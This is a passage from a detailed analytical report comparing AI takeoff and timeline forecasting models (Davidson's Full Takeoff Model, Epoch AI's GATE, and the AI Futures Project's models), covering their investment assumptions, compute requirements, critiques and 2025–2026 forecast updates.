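| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 73 | 11 | 7 |
| 5 | 120 | 23 | 11 |
| 7 | 187 | 45 | 16 |
| 10 | 361 | 128 | 30 |

The first limit takes effect after about three years, when the largest run reaches a tenth of the world's computing power. From then on, its cost grows only as fast as chip production. The ceiling of 1% of GWP would not take effect until about 17 years after wake-up, if the world economy started at $100 trillion and grew by 3% a year. In the best-guess run, full automation arrives about seven years after wake-up, so spending never reaches that ceiling. Davidson notes in Open Philanthropy's summary that this is typical of his simulations.

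The spending surge shortens takeoff, Davidson's term for the time from 20% to 100% automation, but by less than the table might suggest. With the trends in Cotra's sheet, effective compute grows by 0.36 OOMs a year at first and 0.26 later, so a gap of four OOMs takes 11 to 15 years to cross. A simple calculation with Davidson's faster investment gives 8 years. His full simulation includes more delays and bottlenecks, so without automation it takes 12 years, which is within the range from Cotra's trends. Most of the reduction to 5 years therefore comes from AI doing research and enlarging the economy.

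Even so, human investment matters most early on. Davidson calculates that AI adds more to research than growing human effort does once it has automated about 25% of tasks. For spending on computation, the equivalent point is about 45%. Bottlenecks would raise both figures.

Spending has a much larger effect if the effective FLOP gap is small. With a gap of two OOMs, higher investment alone could take the world from 20% to 100% automation in two to three years. In an extreme case in the *Takeoff speeds report*, one large buyer makes a deal for most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and trains a model with 100 times as much computation as any before it. Many of the simulations in which takeoff lasts less than a year combine a small gap with plenty of unused chips.

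Oddly, as Davidson points out, this means developers could rule out such a sudden jump by scaling up their training runs early, while AI was still weak, so that no room remained to do so later. But that might also bring wake-up forward and leave less time for safety work.

### How far spending moves the forecast

Davidson reports how several assumptions affect the date of full automation. The first two rows of the next table compare his model with Cotra's, and the others show the effect of changing a setting within his own model.

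| Assumption | Change in the date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Faster growth in the share of world output spent on the largest run | about 2 years earlier |
| AI speeds up research and economic growth | about 6 years earlier |
| Each doubling of software research yields 2.5 doublings of efficiency, not 1.25 | about 3 years earlier |
| Longer "thinking" can replace some training | about 5 years earlier |
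| Compute requirement of 10³³ FLOP, not 10³⁶ | 6 years earlier |
| Compute requirement of 10³⁹ FLOP, not 10³⁶ | 6 years later |

The last two rows also change the effective FLOP gap, to three and six OOMs. Each OOM in the compute requirement shifts the forecast by about two years, as much as switching between Davidson's spending growth and Cotra's. Researchers disagree about the requirement by many OOMs, so it dominates the forecast.

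The model's main results come from 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The median date for full automation is 2043, with a 10% chance by 2029 and an 80% chance by 2070. Lowering the median compute requirement from about 10³⁶ FLOP to about 10³¹ moves the median date to 2033 and shortens the typical takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives slightly different medians, 2045 for full automation and 3.6 years for takeoff.

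Davidson also varied each input from a cautious to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The seven inputs he lists as mattering most for takeoff speed do not include a spending growth rate. The compute requirement comes first and the effective FLOP gap second, and the other five concern research returns, automation and the use of longer thinking.

This ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. It concerns the length of takeoff, and an input can shift the date of full automation without changing that length. Epoch AI calls the analysis "superficial". In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's study objects that changing one input at a time can mislead, because its effect may depend on the values of the others. The objection applies strongly to spending, because growth in the training share could close most of a gap of one or two OOMs but only a small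 part of a gap of six.

Davidson partly addresses this problem in the random simulations by correlating the inputs. When spending grows quickly in one area, it tends to grow quickly in the others, and low compute requirements tend to go with fast growth because investment then starts from a lower base. He suspects he made these correlations too strong, which would exaggerate the extreme results.

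### The forecast with newer data

The online version's default settings give full automation around 2040, rather than the original best guess of 2044. Allowing longer thinking to replace some training could explain the difference.

Those settings now look slow. In them, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year before AI starts to help, while newer estimates of the recent rate are about 12-fold. Spending on the largest runs alone has grown about 2.5-fold a year, as fast as all three factors together in the original settings. With the newer figures, the model's date for full automation moves from 2040 to late 2034.

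A second change, lowering the compute needed for full automation, has a larger effect. If the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, the model's spacing of tasks implies that full automation needs about 2 × 10³² FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude less than Davidson assumed. This change alone gives a date of 2032, and the two changes together give late 2028. The 2.5% is hard to verify, and anything from 1% to 10% seems defensible.

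Financial limits could instead slow the growth in spending. If spending kept growing at its recent pace after 2030, each leading company would have to pay hundreds of billions of dollars for the data centres behind a new model, and nearly as much again to serve it to customers. Investors would probably refuse unless AGI seemed very close. Scenarios based on the model, which assume that growth in compute and algorithms slows from 2025 onwards, give dates from 2026 to 2035, with an average of about 2030. These scenarios rely partly on separate spreadsheets that omit the model's economic feedback, so they are closer to an extrapolation from the Full Takeoff Model than a new run of it.

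### Objections to the investment assumptions

In the Full Takeoff Model, investment speeds up after wake-up whether or not investors get their money back, because Davidson leaves out their incentives. GATE later tried to model those incentives.

Spending could fall short of this path if AI companies create a great deal of value but capture little of it. Davidson accepts that they might then be unable to raise money for runs much above $5 billion, even after many people had recognised AI's potential. In the simplified example, the largest run costs $187 billion seven years after wake-up. A $5 billion limit would make it 1.6 OOMs smaller, a gap equal to two to four years of growth in effective compute at Davidson's rates without automation. The model also cannot represent a slump. If AI automated the easy tasks and then stalled for lack of good training data, investors might pull out, but simulated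 spending would keep rising.

The best reply is that the incentives to invest look strong enough that the exact theory of investment matters less. For example, a developer about to spend $1 trillion on a training run would gain from paying $500 billion for research that doubled FLOP per dollar. This argument is convincing for a developer already close to AGI, but less so at 6% automation, when a company still has more than five orders of magnitude to go and competitors may take much of the profit.

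Another objection is that wake-up comes earlier if the hardest tasks are assumed to need more compute, and there is no good reason why investors should notice AI sooner in that case. The formula that assigns a compute requirement to each share of tasks uses the effective FLOP gap, even for tasks below the 20% mark. If a user raises the requirement for the hardest tasks from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP and leaves the requirement for 20% of tasks at 10³², the formula lowers the requirements for the easiest tasks, and wake-up arrives about two and a half years sooner. The flaw is easy to repair by tying the lower requirements to the 20% mark alone, but anyone using the original version should be wary of its wake-up dates.

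The model also assumes that companies use AI as soon as it is good enough. Davidson partly allows for delays by choosing a smaller effective FLOP gap. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* doubts that this always works, because a delay can change the course of takeoff as well as its length. Slow adoption would also hold back the economic growth that enlarges training budgets. Davidson expects short delays where they would matter most, in AI research and chip production, because those industries face less regulation and don't have to persuade wary consumers.

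The same reviewer asks for tests of the model against past data and for early predictions that could show whether to trust it. Past spending provides one such test. In his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson estimates that higher spending added about 0.5 OOMs a year to the largest training runs over the previous decade. His central rate after wake-up is 97%, or 0.42 OOMs a year. Training budgets were therefore already growing faster than his post-wake-up rate when, by his own estimate, AI could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks.

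Chip purchases have probably outpaced the model too. If the $20 billion market had grown by 22% a year from 2022, it would have reached about $48 billion in 2026. Big AI firms' capital spending that year is estimated at $755 billion, and if even a third of that pays for chips, chip spending is five times what the model implies. Part of the difference comes from higher prices and from production capacity taken from other kinds of chips, which Davidson didn't mean his 22% to cover. But 22% was far too low as a forecast of growth in the dollars investors would commit.

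## Investment chosen by an optimising planner: GATE

Epoch AI's GATE model bases AI spending on the investors' incentives that Davidson left out. An imaginary planner runs the whole world economy and chooses how much output to invest in AI each year to make people best off in the long run. Spending is therefore endogenous from the first year. GATE has no willingness-to-spend setting where users could enter a growth rate for AI budgets or cap them at a share of GWP. Users can change spending only indirectly, through settings such as the compute requirement, the cost of rapid expansion or the planner's patience.

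### The planner's problem

The planner divides each year's world output among five uses. In slightly simplified notation, the budget constraint in *GATE* is:

*Lc + I_Q + I_H + I_S + I_K ≤ Y*

Y is world output, L is the number of workers and c is consumption per worker. The other four terms are investment in computing hardware (I_Q), chip research (I_H), software research (I_S) and ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery (I_K). The world as a whole cannot borrow, so every dollar spent on chips must be taken from another use. The planner also splits the available computing power between training new models and running existing ones.

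Among all the plans that satisfy the constraint, the planner picks the one with the highest discounted utility, where utility measures how well off people are:

*maximise ∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1 − η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η) dt*

The planner adds up the utility of consumption in every future year and gives later years less weight. The discount rate β is 5% a year by default, and population growth g is 0.25%. The parameter η sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At the default of 1.45, doubling someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth 2.7 times less to them.

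This objective implies a standard rule of growth economics, that an investment is worth making only if its yearly return is at least β plus η times the growth rate of consumption per worker. The required return is about 9% if consumption per worker grows by 3% a year. It rises to 34% if consumption grows by 20% a year, because people who will soon be rich gain little from saving more now.

In GATE, investment in AI earns its return by automating labour. The model starts with 10% of the world's labour tasks already automated and takes its compute requirement for automating all of them, about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, from Cotra's report. Automation stays at 10% until effective compute reaches about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, then rises by about 15 percentage points with each further OOM. Using more compute at inference can replace up to 2.5 OOMs of training, so the largest training run has to reach only about 10²⁸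 FLOP for the first new tasks, 200 times the size of the largest run at the start of 2025, and about 10³⁴ FLOP for the last ones. By default the planner knows this schedule in advance, so it buys hardware well before the automation that will pay for it.

Epoch AI searches for the best plan numerically because no formula gives it directly. A typical search starts from a guess at five free choices in each of 160 years, or 800 numbers, and repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction raises total utility. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* calls this method a "clunky variant of gradient descent". The search can go wrong, so Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and see whether it persists. As a check, the software also solves a much simpler version of the planner's problem, whose answer should never be better than the full solution.

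### What holds spending back

World output is the only absolute limit on AI spending, but much of it is needed for other things. GATE's ordinary capital is worth $450 trillion and wears out at 6.5% a year, so replacing what wears out takes about $29 trillion a year, or 27% of the starting output of $110 trillion. If the planner also spent a quarter of output on AI, less than half would remain for consumption, unless the planner left some worn-out buildings and machines unreplaced.

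Computing hardware wears out much faster, at 30% a year. Epoch AI bases this on the Titan supercomputer, whose 18,688 graphics processors lasted an average of 2.8 years. At 30% a year, less than 7% of the chips bought today would still be running in nine years, so the planner can't stockpile chips for later. The training those chips have done is never lost, however, because GATE treats all training as one continuous run that only grows.

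The last restraint is the adjustment cost. Suppose that chips already installed can do Q FLOP a year, that a dollar buys H FLOP a year at the ordinary price, and that the planner adds a fraction x of the existing stock in one year. At the ordinary price this would cost xQ/H. GATE charges:

*cost = (Q ÷ (χaH)) × ((1 + ax)^χ − 1)*

The exponent χ sets how steeply costs rise, and the timescale a sets how soon they start to matter. Dividing by the ordinary price gives the factor by which haste raises the average cost:

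*cost multiple = ((1 + ax)^χ − 1) ÷ (χax)*

By default, χ is 4 and a is 2 years. Adding 50% to the stock in a year then costs (2⁴ − 1) ÷ 4 = 3.75 times the ordinary price, and adding 100% costs (3⁴ − 1) ÷ 8 = 10 times. The last chip always costs more than the average one, as the final column shows.

| Added to the stock in a year | Growth after depreciation | Average cost multiple | Cost multiple of the last chip |
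|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −20% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 0% | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 20% | 3.75 | 8 |
| 100% | 70% | 10 | 27 |
| 200% | 170% | 39 | 125 |

The formula applies to replacements as well as additions, so even keeping the stock constant costs 2.3 times the ordinary price. It also makes expansion much cheaper if it starts early. Ignoring depreciation and better chips, quadrupling the stock in one year costs ten times as much as doubling it in each of two years.

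The two-year timescale comes from a study of 635 chip factories, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, depending on the region. There is much less evidence for the exponent. Epoch AI uses 2 for ordinary capital, as is common, and assumes that the chip supply chain is considerably harder to expand. In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub calls the assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and asks for a clearer rationale for the formulas. Epoch AI also gives a misleading explanation of quadratic costs. It says that with a timescale of one year, investing the value of the whole stock in a year wastes about 70% of the money, but the formula gives a loss of about 27%.

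### A $25 trillion optimum

Epoch AI calibrates the model to a starting investment of $200 billion a year, a loose estimate based on the $50 billion or so that major AI firms were spending each quarter in 2024. The planner can choose a different amount. Adjustment costs depend on how fast the stock of chips grows, with no extra penalty for a sudden jump in spending from one year to the next.

GATE's planner sharply increases AI investment at the outset. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the optimal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of gross world product. That is 125 times the model's starting calibration and 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres.

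The launch post for *GATE*, published three months earlier, gives somewhat different figures. It says that investment in the world's supply of computing power may exceed 10% of GWP, about 50 times the current level. As an example of an unrealistic prediction, it notes that the default settings immediately assign 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development. The 10% seems to cover only hardware, in which case it doesn't conflict with the larger totals, which include research. The difference between 20% and 24% may come from changes to the model or its settings between March and June.

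A rough calculation from the published defaults shows that the extra money buys little additional hardware. The starting stock can do about 10²⁸ FLOP a year and would cost $10 billion at the ordinary price of 10¹⁸ FLOP a year per dollar. Under the adjustment-cost formula, spending $200 billion in the first year adds 1.3 times the existing stock. Spending all $25 trillion on hardware would add 5.4 times the stock, or about four times as many chips for 125 times the money. The last chip would cost about 1,700 times the ordinary price. At that multiple, an Nvidia H100, which Epoch AI prices at about $40,000 for this purpose, would cost more than $60 million.

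The starting stock may be too small. Epoch AI also cites an estimate of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year for all the AI hardware in the world. With that stock, the extra money buys seven times as many chips, and the last chip costs about 130 times the ordinary price. In either case, the $25 trillion mostly reflects the extra cost of expanding quickly. GATE also treats that cost as resources used up. In a real chip shortage, much of it would be profit for chipmakers, who could spend it on something else.

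The planner pays these prices because full automation would be so valuable. Potlogea and Ho note that fully automated AI would capture much of the roughly $50 trillion the world pays workers each year. Suppose that spending $25 trillion now brought full automation forward by one year, to 2034. Discounted at 5% for nine years, $50 trillion of extra work is worth about $32 trillion, which exceeds the cost. But if people are twice as rich by then, an extra dollar is worth 2.7 times less to them, and the benefit falls to about $12 trillion. The investment is then worthwhile only if the automated economy produces much more than today's wage bill.

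In GATE, AI workers can multiply as fast as the computing power that runs them. With the default settings, economic growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho consider the 2027 figure extremely unlikely.

### The research wedge and investor uncertainty

GATE has two optional add-ons that make the planner behave more like real investors. Both are off by default.

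The first is a research wedge. A company that pays for a better chip or algorithm rarely collects all the benefits, because competitors learn from it and customers get some of the gain for free. With the wedge on, the planner treats each research dollar as a fraction of a dollar, one-eighth by default. According to the paper, the planner makes one plan based on this mistaken assumption and sticks to it, even as research turns out to be more productive than expected. In the later documentation, however, Epoch AI says the wedge also lowers the real returns to society, which makes it a harsher test than intended.

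Potlogea and Ho set the wedge to 10 and found that it barely changed investment in 2025. This is only weak evidence that missing rewards don't matter. In GATE, the rate of technical progress rises with just the 0.14th power of research spending, so dividing a research budget by ten slows progress by only 28%. The wedge also doesn't apply to purchases of computing hardware, even though a company that trains an expensive model can lose much of the benefit to rivals with similar models, just as it can with research. The published formula for the wedge also appears to lack a factor, and as written it makes an extra research dollar look more productive.

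The second add-on makes the planner unsure how far automation will go. The user lists several possible automation curves and gives each a probability. The curves all start out the same, but all except one level off before AI can do every task. Whenever automation passes the level where a curve flattens, the planner rules out that curve and raises the probabilities of the others in proportion. Potlogea and Ho used two curves, with even odds that automation would stop at 30% of tasks or continue to 100%. The planner keeps those odds until automation passes 30%, and is then certain that it will reach 100%.

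Turning on both add-ons lowers investment in 2025 from 24% of GWP to about 15%. That is still more than $16 trillion, about 80 times the calibrated starting value.

The 50% chance of failure is a mild test, because failure still means that AI automates 30% of tasks. Under the default settings, that is enough for growth above 20% a year, so the planner would have good reason to invest even if AI stopped there. Real investors may worry more that AI will stall soon after its current level, which a curve that flattened at 12% or 15% of tasks would represent better. The simulation also always follows the curve that reaches full automation, so the failure the planner allows for never happens.

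Users can also assume that workers never move to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones. With this assumption added, the economy still grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks.

### Underinvestment or a faulty model

GATE calculates how much a planner should spend on AI. Actual spending is still far below that optimum, with big AI firms' capital spending in 2026 estimated at less than 0.7% of world output. The world may be spending far too little, or the model's estimate of what AI investment is worth may be wrong.

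Potlogea and Ho offer several reasons why real investors hold back. AI companies may capture only a small part of the benefits. Investors may expect regulation that slows the adoption of AI, or punitive taxes on unusually high profits. They may doubt that AI can cheaply take over physical work, which would need robots. They may also dislike unknown odds, expect things to stay normal out of habit, or want to do what other investors do. Or they may see flaws in GATE that its designers can't. Potlogea and Ho can't identify the main cause, but they think the results should move people at least somewhat towards the view that current investment is too low.

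The GATE paper cautions that delays in exchanging data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. The model leaves out this limit and shortages of training data, and it doesn't model electricity supply separately. An investor who took any of these constraints seriously would spend less on chips than the planner does.

In his review of GATE, Golub notes that with sufficiently complete markets, competing investors would make the same choices as the planner, except where research benefits people who didn't pay for it. That exception suggests that real companies will underinvest, but he adds that companies in a winner-takes-all race may overinvest to secure a monopoly. They may also overinvest because they don't bear the harm AI may do to people who have no say in its development, for example through weapons or political instability. He doesn't think it's obvious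 that the world does too little AI research. He recommends adding taxes and subsidies to GATE to show how such distortions would change its path.

The economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025), in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, are more critical of the results. Both put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the GATE paper hardly changed their estimates. Benzell argues that even if AI could do all remote work tomorrow, that might be only a quarter of the world's work, and companies would have to automate practically all of it within two years to reach that growth. Fradkin adds that organisations adopting a new technology often spend years reorganising before their output rises.

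Benzell and Fradkin mainly object to the investment rule because the planner receives all the gains from automation and never wastes money on a race. Benzell points out that several leading labs are training similar models, and would divide GATE's training figures by five to allow for the duplication. He acknowledges that this adjustment might delay progress by only a year, because computing power grows so quickly. Fradkin guesses that the difficulty of profiting from a general-purpose technology outweighs the pressure to race, which would leave the world underinvesting overall.

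Benzell would let users enter a saving rate instead of having the planner choose it. Full automation would shift income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share of it, and governments can change national saving by running deficits. A single representative household can't capture either effect. The default results support his case, because the planner's AI budget for 2025 would take up nearly all of the world's gross savings, which Epoch AI puts at about 27% of GWP.

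GATE's formula allows a rough check on how much of the gap between $200 billion and $25 trillion in spending ordinary caution could explain. A buyer keeps adding chips until the last one costs as much as it is worth to them. When spending is high, the cost of the last chip rises roughly with the three-quarters power of total spending. Buyers would therefore choose to spend $200 billion instead of $25 trillion if they expected to gain about 3% of what the planner expects from an extra chip, assuming the chip's full value is similar in both cases. A company would arrive at 3% if it gave AI a 50% chance of stalling, expected to keep a fifth of the benefits, and cut what was left by two-thirds because the payoff was distant and uncertain.

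Whether the world is underinvesting then depends on which of these discounts also apply to society as a whole. A real chance that AI will stall is a good reason for everyone to spend less. A company has a further reason to spend less, because its customers and competitors would receive most of the benefits. Society doesn't share that reason, so to that extent the world does underinvest. GATE can't separate these two reasons because it has no competing firms, prices, wages or interest rates.

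As a forecast of what investors would do, GATE's default model was too high by about two orders of magnitude in its first year. Its $25 trillion figure is also weaker evidence of underinvestment than it appears, because the planner starts without most of the doubts that a sensible government would share with private investors. The growth in actual spending since 2024 suggests that investors were too cautious then, but spending is still far below GATE's optimum.

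### The default date for full automation

With its median settings, GATE predicts AGI in 2034, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Here AGI means AI that could do every labour task, including physical ones, since GATE assumes that AI needs no robots or other special equipment for them. Benzell read the date from the online version as roughly 2035 or 2040. The launch post says only that, even with conservative assumptions, the world could assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

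The date of full automation depends heavily on the compute requirement. At 10⁴¹ FLOP, the highest value users can enter, Benzell puts full automation in the second half of the century. Even in his most pessimistic run, growth reaches 10% a year by 2030, which he takes as a sign that GATE doesn't allow for a future without a takeoff.

The 2034 date also assumes that the planner's spending began in 2025, which it did not. This assumption overstates the number of new chips much less than it overstates spending, because adjustment costs use up most of the extra money. The planner gets four to seven times as many new chips in the first year, a lead of 0.6 to 0.8 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or about a year of growth at the 0.7 OOMs a year that Davidson expects. The lead could widen in later years, as the planner keeps investing heavily and faster economic growth enlarges the budget.

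Some critics think GATE is too slow despite this spending. In *Comments from Ryan*, Ryan Greenblatt says it handles the reinvestment of automation revenue in new chip factories better than earlier models. But as far as he can tell, it effectively leaves out superhuman AI, which he considers a fatal omission. AI that thought faster or better than people might speed up research, build factories more quickly or even bypass the existing chip industry. When he ran GATE's 95th-percentile scenario, the result was much less aggressive than his median expectation. He spent about three hours on the review, skipped some sections and wasn't sure whether other settings would have brought the model closer to his views.

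His complaint about research fits GATE's equations. Money is the only input to research in the model, so better AI speeds up research only by making the world richer. A hundredfold increase in the software research budget less than doubles the pace of progress. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE could produce very rapid software improvement only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000% a year.

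## Compute growth entered directly: the AI Futures Project's models

In the AI Futures Project's models, the modellers directly enter how much computing power the leading AI company will have in each future year, along with a separate path for the size of its research staff. The models have no spending rule, unlike GATE, in which a planner decides how much to invest.

The AI Futures Project's models also set the compute requirement differently. Cotra, Davidson and GATE derived it from the human brain, whereas the AI Futures Project argues that benchmark results now give better evidence. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures each system's "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks, in human working time, that the system completes at a given success rate, such as 80%. The AI Futures Model extrapolates the time horizon to the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's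 software engineers.

### Inside the AI Futures Model

The model measures the leading company's computing power as a number of Nvidia H100s and splits it in fixed percentages between training, experiments and running AI coders. Effective compute is training compute times software efficiency, as in Davidson's identity but without the dollar term.

Software efficiency improves through research effort, which is the product of two things. One is research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The other is experiment throughput, X, which combines experiment compute C with coding labour L:

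*X = (α × C^(0.65ρ) + (1 − α) × L^(0.5ρ))^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155*

The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 make returns diminish, so doubling experiment compute counts as only a 57% increase. Because ρ is slightly negative, a shortage of either input limits how much the other can contribute. With equal weights and both inputs starting at 1, halving experiment compute lowers throughput by about a fifth, and cutting it tenfold lowers throughput by 55%.

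Research effort then raises software efficiency S:

*dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × research effort*

A positive β means that each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last.

These equations contain no price, budget or share of GDP, so spending affects the compute path only through the modellers' judgement when they set it. The AI Futures Project lists investment among the limits that could slow compute growth, along with chip production, recruitment and energy. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, wrote in August 2026 that he had become more optimistic about capital spending on AI since December, but that nobody had updated the input paths.

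### How slower compute growth delays the Automated Coder

If compute and labour grow at steady rates and research taste stays fixed, the equations imply that software efficiency eventually grows at roughly this rate:

*g(S) ≈ (α × 0.65 × g(C) + (1 − α) × 0.5 × g(L)) ÷ β*

Compute growth therefore counts twice, once through the size of training runs and once through the number of experiments.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that computing power for every use grows by 0.5 OOMs a year, coding labour grows by 0.2 OOMs a year, and α and β are both 0.5. Software efficiency then grows by about 0.43 OOMs a year and effective compute by about 0.93. The table shows what happens if compute growth halves today and the Automated Coder needs 3 OOMs more effective compute.

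| Compute growth | Years until the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5 OOMs a year | 3.2 |
| Halves for training only | 4.4 |
| Halves for training and experiments | 5.2 |

Smaller training runs cause 1.2 of the 2 years of delay, and fewer experiments cause the rest. The second effect builds up slowly because the company keeps its existing chips and adds new ones at a lower rate. After one year, software growth in this example is still 0.37 OOMs per year, and after three years it is 0.31, falling toward 0.26.

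The example leaves out AI's own contribution. The delay would be longer in the full model, because slower growth in effective compute also postpones the automation of individual coding tasks, and a company with fewer chips can run fewer AI coders.

In this model, a change in the growth rate matters much more than the rate itself. The modellers start from METR's trend in time horizon by calendar date and convert it into a trend per OOM using their estimate of recent growth in effective compute. If they doubled that estimate, each doubling of the time horizon would take twice as many OOMs. The Automated Coder would then be twice as many OOMs away, and its date would stay the same. In Cotra's sheet, by contrast, faster spending growth brings the date forward because the compute requirement doesn't depend on it.

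The conversion can go wrong if the modellers misjudge how much growth in effective compute was behind recent progress. Until August 2026, they estimated that growth as though AI were not yet speeding up research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that this made the estimate too low, so the Automated Coder looked closer than it should have.

### April 2025: the path behind *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario, which came with a separate compute forecast, predicts AI systems trained with 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 by 2027. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so training compute would have to grow between 4-fold and 6-fold a year, depending on when in 2027 the training takes place. Epoch AI estimates that it has historically grown 4.4-fold a year, which is near the bottom of that range.

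The forecast starts from how much factories can produce. It projects that output of high-bandwidth memory and chip packaging will each grow about 1.6-fold a year from 2025 to 2027. Wafer production grows only 1.1-fold a year, but the share of wafers used for AI grows 1.5-fold, so the supply of wafers for AI grows at nearly the same rate. The largest training run can grow faster than chip production only if chips improve, the leading company gets a larger share of them, or one run uses a larger share of the company's supply. Those two shares can't keep rising indefinitely, which is a good reason to expect growth in the largest training run to slow even if factories keep expanding at the same pace.

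The accompanying timelines model forecast when AI would reach the level of a "superhuman coder", meaning an AI as productive as a company whose coders were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times faster and were 30 times as numerous. The model allowed for changes in compute growth, though more crudely than its successor, and treated labour as the only input to software research. In the model, a chip shortage could therefore make training runs smaller but not reduce the number of experiments. A separate takeoff model, which covered the period after the superhuman coder, assumed no growth in compute.

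With every input at its median, the simpler of the project's two timelines methods predicts a superhuman coder in January 2027 if each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and in September 2028 if every doubling is equally hard. When the modellers drew inputs at random, using the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, the median arrival date was August 2027.

That median moved to November 2029 after two outside critics, the blogger titotal and Peter Johnson, found errors and weaknesses in the model. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Nine months of the delay came from one bug, unrelated to compute growth, in the code that estimated how much AI was already speeding up research.

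### December 2025: slower growth and a limit on experiments

In the AI Futures Model, the leading company's compute and staff grow more slowly than in the April version. With median inputs, a superhuman coder arrives in December 2031, almost five years later than the January 2027 date. The AI Futures Project breaks down the difference as follows.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
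| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New estimates for other inputs, mainly the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as an input to research | 1 year |

Slower compute growth and slower hiring together account for one year of the delay, so slower compute growth accounts for at most about a fifth of the total. Adding experiment compute changes the model's structure so that the same chips also limit how much the company can learn. The largest part of the delay comes partly from a bug and partly from neglecting the rising difficulty of software research. The April model in effect assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would keep improving twice as fast forever.

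Daniel Kokotajlo gives a further reason to expect slower growth. From 2024, companies rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by practising tasks, and he thinks this may explain why METR's trend sped up. While reinforcement learning took up only a small part of training compute, companies could multiply it quickly at little cost. Once it takes up most of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does. Progress could then slow even if companies kept buying chips at the same rate.

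Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, which is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and for shortages of training data. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029.

Letting compute grow also changed the takeoff forecast. In the April takeoff model, progress depended entirely on whether AI could improve its own software faster and faster. Superintelligence followed quickly if it could, but otherwise might take a very long time. In the new model, the supply of chips keeps growing, so a company whose software gains taper off can still reach superintelligence later. The AI Futures Project says this is why the new model assigns lower probabilities to both very fast and very slow takeoffs.

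### The 2026 updates

In the project's February 2026 review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, though compute growth was mostly on schedule. The possible exception was the size of the largest training run. Their best guess was that no company had used substantially more compute on one run than OpenAI had for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, but they were very unsure because companies keep these figures secret.

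If that guess is right, the most prominent input in the scenario's compute forecast had stalled for a year while AI kept improving at coding. Companies may have moved their growing stock of chips to experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers. The largest run alone may therefore be a poor guide to the pace of AI progress.

The same analysis contains the clearest published test of how slower input growth affects takeoff. In the scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence over the course of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When Lifland and Kokotajlo used the AI Futures Model to account for slower growth in training compute and staff, the period became mid-2028 to mid-2030. Measured from February 2026, the later dates imply that slower input growth reduces the average pace by roughly a fifth.

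The changes later in 2026 had other causes. The AI Futures Project reports that the April update that moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder to mid-2028 also moved Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters had shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. For Kokotajlo, that alone cuts the remaining wait by about a quarter if doublings stay equally hard. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. Neither change alters the compute path.

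In August the forecasters added two more ways to set the compute requirement. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the excess over 1. The excess would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. This simple version has no compute input. If a slowdown cut the pace of doubling by a fifth from the start, the growth would take 27 months, until about November 2028.

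*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* keeps the December input paths and reports only slightly earlier dates overall. Halstead called those paths "somewhat rough" and pointed to a rumoured "pretraining overhang" that could make progress in 2026 faster than they allow for. In the update, all three forecasters now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government limit on chips or training would be a reason to expect later dates than theirs.

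Another change in August made compute more important after the Automated Coder arrives. The model now explicitly simulates the training run of the leading AI system. A better algorithm no longer improves that system immediately, because the company must first train with it, which takes time and chips. This makes takeoff somewhat slower and reduces the chance of a very fast one. It also lets users test policies that would slow AI development by restricting compute.

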